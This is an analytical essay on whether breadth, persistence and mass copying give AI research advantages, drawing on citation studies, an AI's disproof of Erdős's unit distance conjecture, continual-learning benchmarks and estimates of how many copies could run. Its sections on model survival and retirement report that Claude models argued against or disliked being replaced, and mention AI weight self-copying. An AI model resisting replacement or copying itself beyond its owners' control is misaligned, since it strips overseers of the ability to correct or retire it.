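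Published papers give some idea of how valuable unusual combinations are. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Jones and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For each paper, they took every pair of works in its bibliography and noted which journals the two came from. They then compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur if scientists cited at random. In 1980, for example, papers often cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia*, but seldom with *Life Sciences*.

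They classed a paper as highly conventional if its typical pairing was more common than that of most papers, and as having unusual pairings if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| Hits per 100 papers | With unusual pairings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

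So the most successful papers drew mainly on work that scientists often cite together and added a little from elsewhere. A system with expert depth in every field could do the same by working within one field and borrowing from the others. A system that knows only a little about everything may benefit less, since papers with unusual pairings but no conventional base did only slightly better than average.

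The same data also favour teams. Unusual pairings appeared in 49.7% of papers by three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers, and the team papers were just as conventional in the rest of their references. Specialists who work together evidently do bring in ideas from other fields.

Later work has confirmed the pattern but raised doubts about its meaning. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, reproduced the relationship in a different database of almost 38 million papers. Fontana, Iori and colleagues, in *New and atypical combinations*, tested such measures on 230,854 physics articles and found that the measure of unusual pairings overlaps with measures of interdisciplinarity. A high score may therefore mean only that a paper crosses disciplines, not that its idea is new.

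Citations are also an imperfect measure of value. Ke and colleagues review evidence that novel papers often gain recognition late and that reviewers rate novel research proposals lower, so a count after eight years may miss some of the best work. It is also unclear whether unusual references cause papers to be cited more. Able scientists may both read widely and write papers that others cite, in which case adding an unusual reference to an ordinary paper would not help it.

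### Patel's objection

If breadth is so useful, language models should have shown its benefits early, because they absorbed most of what people have written years before they could do expert work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes a version in which Patel observed that the models had memorised nearly all human knowledge and yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure, which is almost exactly what Swanson had done with fish oil.

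According to Noah Carl's *Is AI good for science*, Amodei replied that he wasn't sure why, but that it would change as models grew. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who posted Patel's question on Marginal Revolution, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. By February 2025 he found that less clear. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought the problem was the kind of system developers were building. Slashdot reported in 2025 that he believed the field was producing "overly compliant helpers" that fill in the blanks between known facts, and that a breakthrough takes a system that questions its own training data.

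The objection was strong in early 2025. It showed at least that a model can store many fields in one set of weights without using them together. The first well-documented answer came in May 2026, from mathematics rather than medicine.

### The unit distance problem

The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, got more pairs by shrinking the grid. On a large grid of whole-number points, a typical point has only four others at distance 1 but sixteen at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes one unit, a typical point has sixteen others one unit away. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement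 could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026) that an internal model had found arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Doubling the number of points therefore multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02 instead of 2. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* puts this gain at roughly one percent per doubling. The conjecture had ruled out any lasting gain. The maximum number of pairs is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, is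 much higher.

Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and traced its ideas in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The main tool came from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Erdős's grid corresponds to the simplest case, the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares depend on how its prime factors, 5 and 13, factor further in this system.

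The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose another number system and use more and more primes. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's result again whichever system one picks, so there is no hint that changing the system could help. The model instead kept a limited set of primes and moved through an endless sequence of increasingly complicated systems. As the systems grow, the chosen primes break into more factors, which combine to give rapidly more numbers of size exactly 1. Adding one of these numbers to a point gives a second point one unit away. The points start as a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the last step projects a bounded piece of it onto the plane.

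The construction fails if the systems become unwieldy too quickly. To avoid this, the model used a theory dating back to Golod and Shafarevich, which guarantees an infinite "tower" of suitable systems. Number theorists knew the theory well, and others had already applied such towers to error-correcting codes and to packing spheres in many dimensions. Experts were surprised that the theory had consequences for distances on a flat surface.

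### How much of this was breadth?

The mathematicians' remarks show how specialisation had divided the necessary knowledge among them. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the solution in detail. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar know that theory but had never come across the problem. Daniel Litt suggests that cases like this should make mathematicians somewhat uncomfortable, because the incentives to specialise may have led them to miss good results.

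But knowing both fields wasn't enough either. Thomas Bloom lists what a human discoverer would have needed:

1. to spend significant time on the problem;
2. to try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed;
3. to think other number systems worth a long exploration;
4. to know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing results would complete the argument.

Only the fourth is clearly a matter of breadth. The others concern patience and a willingness to go against received opinion, and Jacob Tsimerman's experience shows how much these matter. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems, and had thought of letting their complexity grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. The model had no career to waste, and according to Shankar, its working notes record ideas from many parts of mathematics,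 most of them attempts to build a counterexample.

This result answers Patel's objection in its original form, since a model did connect distant fields in a way that led to a discovery. It also counts against the idea that models can only be compliant, because the result contradicted the majority view of the experts whose work the model had learned from. Gowers expected AI to solve many more problems soon, including some that would be harder to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The unit distance result is unusually good evidence about breadth, because specialists wrote down where each idea came from.

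It doesn't show that models now find such links reliably, and Wood points out that a single success doesn't reflect all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models on entire lists of problems, some of which they solved. That approach suits mathematics, where a failed attempt uses some computing time. Patel's example was a medical cure, and bad leads in medicine are much more expensive to follow up.

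### Would a team have found it?

Wood believes that if someone had assembled the expertise of the nine authors a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have succeeded in about the time they spent studying the AI's solution. Swanson's discovery supports a similar view, because he worked outside medicine and made it in the 1980s from the published literature, without AI. Together with the finding that teams cite unusual combinations more often than single authors, this makes a reasonable case that specialists with good search tools can get most of the benefit of breadth.

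Wood's imaginary team has an important advantage, though, because someone has told it to look for a counterexample. Gowers treats this as the first hint an expert would need, and an especially valuable one because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Someone has also chosen the team's members, which requires knowing that a problem about points on a plane calls for number theorists. Wood says that without the AI's proof, no one had a particular reason to assemble such a group or agree to join it.

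A search tool has the same limitation. It is very good at confirming a link somebody already suspects, but a geometer can't use it to find out which unfamiliar theory to look up. Specialists could instead meet in every possible combination. With a hundred specialists, each would attend 99 one-hour meetings to cover all the pairs, which is less than three weeks' work. Covering every group of three would take each of them 4,851 hours, or well over two years, and an hour is hardly enough to explain class field theory to a geometer. An AI also has to use computing time on every combination it considers, but it doesn't have to persuade specialists to meet.

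The evidence therefore favours assumption 2 for starting inquiries that nobody would have thought to convene a team for, in fields where answers are easy to check. Once people know which experts a problem needs, there is little sign that one mind does better than a good team. The size of the advantage is also unclear, because the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was both unusually persistent and unusually broad in its knowledge, and no one can say which mattered more. A fairer test would give the same unsolved problems and the same amount of compute to one general model and to a group of models each trained in a single field.

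## What does it mean for an AI to be immortal, and what would that add?

When an expert dies, any knowledge they had not written down or taught is lost. Writers who call AI immortal mean that an AI's knowledge need not be lost this way. Assumption 3 requires the system to keep learning as well as survive.

### Hinton on mortal and immortal computation

Hinton's contrast between immortal digital models and knowledge that dies with its device goes back to a 2022 paper mainly about a new way to train neural networks. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) credits that paper with coining the term "mortal computation". A digital chip treats every voltage as either a 0 or a 1, so small physical differences between two chips don't affect the result. Any suitable machine can therefore run the same weights with practically the same behaviour.

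Hinton says this exactness requires extra energy and precise manufacturing. An analogue machine could use much less power by computing directly with physical quantities such as currents, even if its parts were imperfect. If one part let through 3% too much current, the machine would learn settings that compensated for the fault, and those settings would be wrong for every other machine. Its knowledge would be lost when it stopped working. The owner could train a newer machine to imitate its outputs before then, but Hinton compares this to education, which is slow.

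The barrier may be less firm than that. In *Hinton*, a pseudonymous commentator, the gears to ascension (2023), suggests that engineers could scan an analogue chip, load an approximate copy into a second chip and then let the second learn from the first. The copy would still be inexact, but perhaps closer to the original than teaching alone could make it.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may need computation that is inseparable from its hardware. If so, the most capable systems would no longer be easy to copy. Today's leading models are all digital, so this is speculation about later designs.

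Immortality in Hinton's narrow sense means that an AI's knowledge doesn't depend on any particular machine. The knowledge still disappears if somebody deletes every copy.

### Four kinds of survival

An AI's weights, the memories it gathers in use, its aims and its line of successor models can each survive without the others.

A model's weights can be kept after it stops running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the company's current and former models, gives June 2026 as the date Claude Opus 4 went out of service, and the company has promised to keep the model's weights. Restarting the model would restore the skills it had at release, but not its conversations since then unless someone had saved them separately.

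An AI's memories can last after its weights are no longer in use. For example, an agent that has kept a company's accounts for a year may leave a folder of notes about odd invoices and customers who pay late. The company can give that folder to a model from a different developer.

A developer can change a model's aims by training it further, while most of its knowledge stays. The developer can also pass the aims on to a model with new weights by training it towards the same values. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values.

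A line of models can also continue while attitudes within it change. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight, writing on behalf of Anima Labs, a research lab that objects to retirement, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained the newer models to be less averse, since it has described such training as part of its response to the tests.

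Whether a model lives on in a better successor depends on which kind of survival one cares about. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model, interviewed about its retirement, said it hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview context can bias such answers, so they are poor evidence about identity. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether even an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instance of the old one, and a successor with different weights resembles the original much less than a copy does.

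For capability, whether a successor is the same AI matters less than what it can do. If it has all its predecessor's skills and more, no capability has been lost. But if successive versions of Claude count as one long-lived system, the fair comparison is with a medical school rather than a single doctor. Doctors have trained their successors for many centuries, and nobody regards them as one immortal physician. Persistence then gives AI an advantage only if its handovers are faster or lose less than human ones.

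### What death costs, and what it makes room for

Humans take a long time to train their replacements. The inventors in Jones's patent data typically made their first invention at about 29. An inventor who started at that age and stopped work at 65 would have spent 45% of their life until then preparing, and the next generation would have to do the same.

An expert's death also sets back the people who worked with them, as Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. Using the keywords and wording of published articles, they mapped 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent papers. They then compared how activity changed after the death in these subfields and in 31,142 similar ones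 where the associated eminent scientist was still alive. This removes changes that affected all subfields alike, such as the general growth in publishing.

After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, fully making up for the fall within five years. The number of papers by these other authors among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not clearly change. Most of these authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and most of the growth came from papers that did not build on the star's work.

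Stars had seldom kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judged grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter outsiders, because the influx was larger after the deaths of the more accomplished scientists.

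This finding suggests that an expert who never leaves is not always an asset. An AI that remained the leading authority in a field for a century might discourage rival approaches throughout that time, particularly if most researchers consulted it before choosing a project. Its owners could train other models to take different approaches, but getting attention might be as hard for those models as it is for rival scientists.

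The study doesn't show that fields are better off when their stars die. It leaves out the star's own papers, so it doesn't count the work the star would have gone on to do. Everyone else's total output rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

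### How much would extra centuries add?

The value of a long life depends on whether skill keeps growing. If an expert's skill grew by 3% a year, compounded, it would be 3.3 times its starting level after 40 years, about the length of a career, and about 370 times after 200 years.

Now suppose an expert's skill has a ceiling, and each year the expert closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After 40 years the expert has closed 98.5% of the original gap, so another 160 years can add at most the last 1.5%. A system that learns nothing after its first day would not improve in either period.

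Each curve probably fits some kinds of work. People can only get so good at filling in a simple tax return, but research has no such obvious limit because it can draw on new discoveries and instruments. No one has worked long enough to show whether one person's skill at research could compound for 200 years.

Skill can also compound within an institution. Suppose five experts work for 40 years each, one after another, with the same 3% annual growth, and each newcomer starts with half the skill their predecessor finished with. After 200 years, the fifth expert has about 23 times the skill the first one started with, compared with 370 times for an expert who never died. If each handover loses only a tenth, the fifth expert reaches about 240 times. An immortal expert's advantage over a good university therefore depends heavily on how much knowledge is lost between generations, and textbooks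 and long apprenticeships exist to keep that loss small.

### Why a model in use does not gain experience

Most current models, at least in their weights, are like the system that learns nothing after its first day. Developers fix the weights before release, and using the model does not change them. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories in the table of mental abilities in section 2.

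The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on what happens to it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the problem. The same weights contribute to many skills, so a change that reduces errors in contract law may spoil the model's French. If the developer protects the old skills by allowing only tiny changes, the model can hardly learn anything new. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

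Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or adding fresh capacity for each new task. Hou and colleagues report that mixing in a small share of old text and adjusting the speed of learning let two models, the larger with 10 billion weights, absorb large new collections of text with almost no loss on the old material. Some apparent forgetting is also recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it properly.

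Other results in the survey are less encouraging. When researchers repeatedly trained models of 1 to 7 billion weights to follow new kinds of instruction, the models got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension, and the larger models declined more. Training on a sequence of new tasks can also weaken a model's safety training. A company that let every working instance change its own weights would therefore have to keep testing every instance, whereas today it can test one set of weights before release.

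A second obstacle is loss of plasticity. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard neural networks gradually become worse at learning when they face a long series of tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that some are always ready to learn. Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in this claim because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from experience.

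### Learning from notes and history

Developers mostly work around fixed weights by giving the model a record of its past. The simplest record is the text of everything that has happened so far, which the model rereads as it works. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and the record of a long job eventually exceeds that limit. The surrounding software then has to summarise the history, or store notes elsewhere and fetch the relevant ones.

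*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much such systems learn on the job. In one of its six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers what the names mean should improve steadily. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

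Asawa and colleagues ran each system on the same problems with its history and again from scratch, then measured the improvement as a share of the most that was possible. For example, a system that scored 40 out of 100 from scratch and 55 with experience would capture 15 of the 60 available points, or 25%. The best actual result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model captured 18.2% when it had to keep its own notepad. ACE, a system built to manage memories, captured 8.6% and cost more to run than any other. The researchers often saw agents persist in early mistakes even after feedback had contradicted them.

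Newer models can use experience to make faster early progress on related problems. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, including one running on Claude Opus 5, on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem by default. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while the other started afresh. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the versions that kept their history led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

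Experience therefore helped the agents find good solutions sooner, but it did not reliably lead them to better ones. Saving time is valuable, but people expect more than that from experience. A surgeon with 20 years in the job is expected to get better results than a beginner, as well as to finish earlier. The test may also understate the benefit of experience, because a few half-hour problems leave little time for it to build up. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs.

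As of late 2026, leading models can learn something from a record of their work, but they miss much of what they could learn from it. The next section considers whether many copies could pool what they learn.

### Owners, electricity and retirement

A stored model needs chips and electricity to do anything. Somebody has to pay for them, and owners usually stop paying quite soon. The retired models on Anthropic's list with dates in their names went out of service between one year and just over two years after those dates. The company retires old models to make room for new ones.

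In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep old models available for research and to respect users' attachment to particular ones. It also hoped to make models less likely to misbehave to avoid being replaced, and thought models might conceivably have interests of their own.

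The promise covers storage, which is cheap. Keeping models in service costs much more, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users.

Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o have campaigned for something similar, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and set 23 October as the last day software developers could use its earliest version. One campaigner has asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, but not its training data or methods. Publication would protect a model better than one company's promise, since thousands of people could hold copies.

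An owner may also have good reasons to destroy a model. *On model weight preservation*, a response to Anthropic's promise, argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous AI could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the AI might copy them elsewhere. Owners may lose some of their control anyway. Anthropic reports experiments suggesting that small models may be only months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens, but the leading models need far more hardware.

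Falling costs will make old models easier to keep running, though perhaps by less than it first appears. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year, and more efficient algorithms for about 3. Some of the algorithmic gain comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, which doesn't make the old model cheaper to run. Hardware improvements alone would cut the cost of running the same weights about 58-fold in ten years. A newer model that did the same work would be much cheaper to run.

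Shulman and Bostrom foresaw this pressure, arguing that owners would often erase "obsolete" digital minds to free the hardware for more productive ones. Minds that could last a very long time might therefore have very short lives. Anthropic's promise keeps old models from being erased, but newer ones still replace them.

The part of assumption 3 about survival is therefore technically sound, but the part about learning is still mostly unproven for any single model. Knowledge accumulates mainly from one model to the next, as developers train each new version, and section 7 considers how fast this can happen. That may be enough for the weaker claim in subjects that people can learn from books, because a new model can start work knowing more law than a lawyer with 40 years in practice. The claim does require continual learning where the expertise concerns particular people or places, such as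 a ward sister's knowledge of her own patients and staff, because none of that is in the training data.

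## Would a million copies do a million times the work?

A developer can run as many copies of one stored model as its chips allow. When every copy has a separate job, output grows almost in step with the number of copies, so a million copies can fill in about a million times as many tax returns as one. Copies that all work on one problem, such as designing a vaccine, add much less because they repeat one another's ideas, share the same blind spots and have to wait for results. Large organisations of experts mostly exist to work on such problems, so the stronger claim depends on how much output is lost in these ways.

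### How many copies could run?

Training a model takes far more computing than any task it later performs. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chips also calculate how to adjust its weights. Running the finished model skips the adjustment, so it takes about a third as much computing per token. The computing used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens could therefore run it for roughly 60 trillion more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, based on 380 words a minute. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens is as much as a million people think in a working year.

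Copies don't need separate computers either. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains that language models process many users' text in parallel. The chips hold one set of weights, and each extra instance needs only its own working memory and share of the calculation.

Holden Karnofsky made an early estimate of the number of copies in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposed that an AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer would arrive around 2036, and would take 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The training compute could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

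Both numbers came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain as a guide to how much computing such an AI would need. The figure for running the AI was a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate instead, with the same training compute, would cut the answer to 30 million copies. But the report's central estimate for training compute was also higher, and using both central estimates would have given more copies overall. *Counting AGIs* also quotes a smaller estimate for a model that already existed, of something like 300,000 parallel copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second.

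Later estimates start from the number of tokens companies can produce. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per worker gives 80 million human-equivalent workers, but this treats a model's token as equal to a token of human thought. On software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch got a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

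Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation for AI researchers in their supplementary material. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models averaged 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's day. That gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. If the token count is wrong by a factor of ten either way, the figure could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

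This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much compute as today's models. That may be optimistic, since the 500,000-token figure comes from models that had not reached that level, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs might need much more compute. If each day's work took a hundred times as much, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000.

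Falling costs could make up for this fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold difference would disappear in less than two years. But prices also reflect competition between sellers, so computing costs may be falling more slowly. The world's capacity to run agents also rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

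*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its worldwide estimates on the supply of memory chips, which limits how many AI processors manufacturers can make. It estimates that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Because agents work through nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model.

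Li and Bye count hours of work and don't adjust for quality. Most of the hardware will also be used for other things, such as training new models. But all the estimates imply that one developer could run far more copies than any company has employees, provided that expert-level models aren't vastly more expensive than current ones.

### Duplicated effort

A car maker that doubles its workers, land and machines can at least double its output by building a second, identical factory. Research is different, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second team that repeats the first team's work produces a second copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing.

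Economists often describe the effect with a power law, in which the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ (lambda). Doubling the rate takes twice as many copies if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

| λ | Effect of doubling the copies | Effect of a million copies compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times the output | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | about 16,000 times |
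| 1 | 2 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.4 | 2.64 times | about 250 million times |

The last row, which may look absurd, uses λ = 1.40, the average Chan and colleagues get from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research. Taken literally, this value means that researchers make one another more productive, however many there are. There are good reasons not to apply it to copies. The estimates measure research effort by the number of people who published papers in each branch, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. Compute also grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and the models may fail for enormous research workforces.

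Even a low λ doesn't rule out the stronger claim, because human organisations duplicate work too. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence (see section 1) requires an AI to match ten years of work by a group of tens of thousands of experts in a year or less. Suppose the group has 20,000 members and the developer runs 20 million copies, each as good as one of them. The copies outnumber the experts a thousand to one. If the same λ applies to both, the copies make progress about 32 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and 126 times as fast at λ = 0.7, well above the required tenfold. With 2 million copies, the lowest number in Chan and colleagues' range, progress is exactly ten times as fast at λ = 0.5.

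But identical copies probably duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they all start out the same. A developer can assign each copy a different approach, but somebody has to think of the approaches, and there are far fewer obvious ones than copies.

No one has measured λ for copies of a single model. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and looking for the point where extra agents mostly repeat others' work. The experiment would have to run for a fixed period, because progress also slows for a separate reason: ideas become harder to find as a project goes on.

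### Shared mistakes

Copies can also be wrong in the same way. Suppose that *n* judges estimate how long a bridge will last, and an engineer takes the average. All of them make errors of about the same size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average is then as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

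independent judges. At ρ = 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth almost exactly 2. Even at ρ = 0.01, a million are worth only 100. The limit is always 1/ρ, so once there are many judges, an engineer gains more from finding a few who think differently than from adding another million of the same.

The formula applies to judgements that somebody combines, so it doesn't mean that a million copies do only the work of two. A million copies could each prepare a different client's tax return, but if the model has misread a rule, every client the rule affects would get the same wrong answer. A million human accountants would make more varied mistakes, and some would notice mistakes that others had made.

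Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. The 60% figure isn't a value of ρ, so it can't go straight into the formula. Still, if models from rival companies share this many mistakes, copies of one model are likely to share more.

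Further training may make the copies less alike. Trammell agrees that today's instances are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed with him. But a neural network is far easier to alter than a brain, so Trammell expects further training to eventually make teams of AIs more diverse than teams of people. The study of 350 models gives some reason for doubt, since models trained separately by different companies still made similar errors.

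### When it pays to try again

Repeated attempts at the same task can help because language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one model can take quite different routes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. If the success rate were one in a million, 300 attempts would almost certainly all fail, and reaching 95% would take about 3 million.

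Experiments in 2024 showed how well this can work. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues gave models thousands of attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. In one test, on real bugs reported in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Later models do far better on a single attempt, but repeated attempts have remained useful, especially for mathematical proofs.

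The software faults suited the method because each program came with tests that could identify a working repair. When Brown and colleagues had no automatic check, they took the most common answer or asked another model to score the candidates. Both approaches stopped improving after a few hundred attempts because they couldn't reliably pick out rare correct answers, even though the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

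Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts will be right about 98% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. More votes make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct.

A large supply of copies is therefore most useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Many of the results in section 2, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solved problems of this kind. Copies help much less with a decision such as whether to merge two companies, because a thousand plausible plans don't make it easier for the board to choose. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius.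 In terms of the example, a mediocre researcher's chance of solving the problem would then be effectively zero.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Some work can't start until other work has finished. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, and five of those weeks are steps that each depend on the result of the last. A million copies could finish the other 95 weeks of work almost at once, but the project would still take five weeks, so no number of copies could make it more than 20 times faster.

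Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers using today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that the tools available at any moment limit how many researchers a project can use. He thinks AI will raise this limit sharply at first, because new instances can share code and experimental results without years of education. Raising it further is itself a research problem.

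Faster copies help with some of these steps. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. One such copy would get through the five weeks in the example in about 17 hours if all that time were spent thinking, but would still need five weeks if it were spent waiting for cells to grow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he also notes that the physical world or the software they use may respond more slowly.

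Copies may also have to share equipment. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. With one plausible setting and a fixed amount of compute, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress in AI software only about 30-fold. If researchers and compute have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(1/0.2), or 32, where 0.2 measures how poorly one input replaces the other. At 0.5 the ceiling would be only 4, and at 0.1 it would be 1,024. Because the result depends so heavily on one uncertain number, it is better evidence that a ceiling might exist than of where it is.

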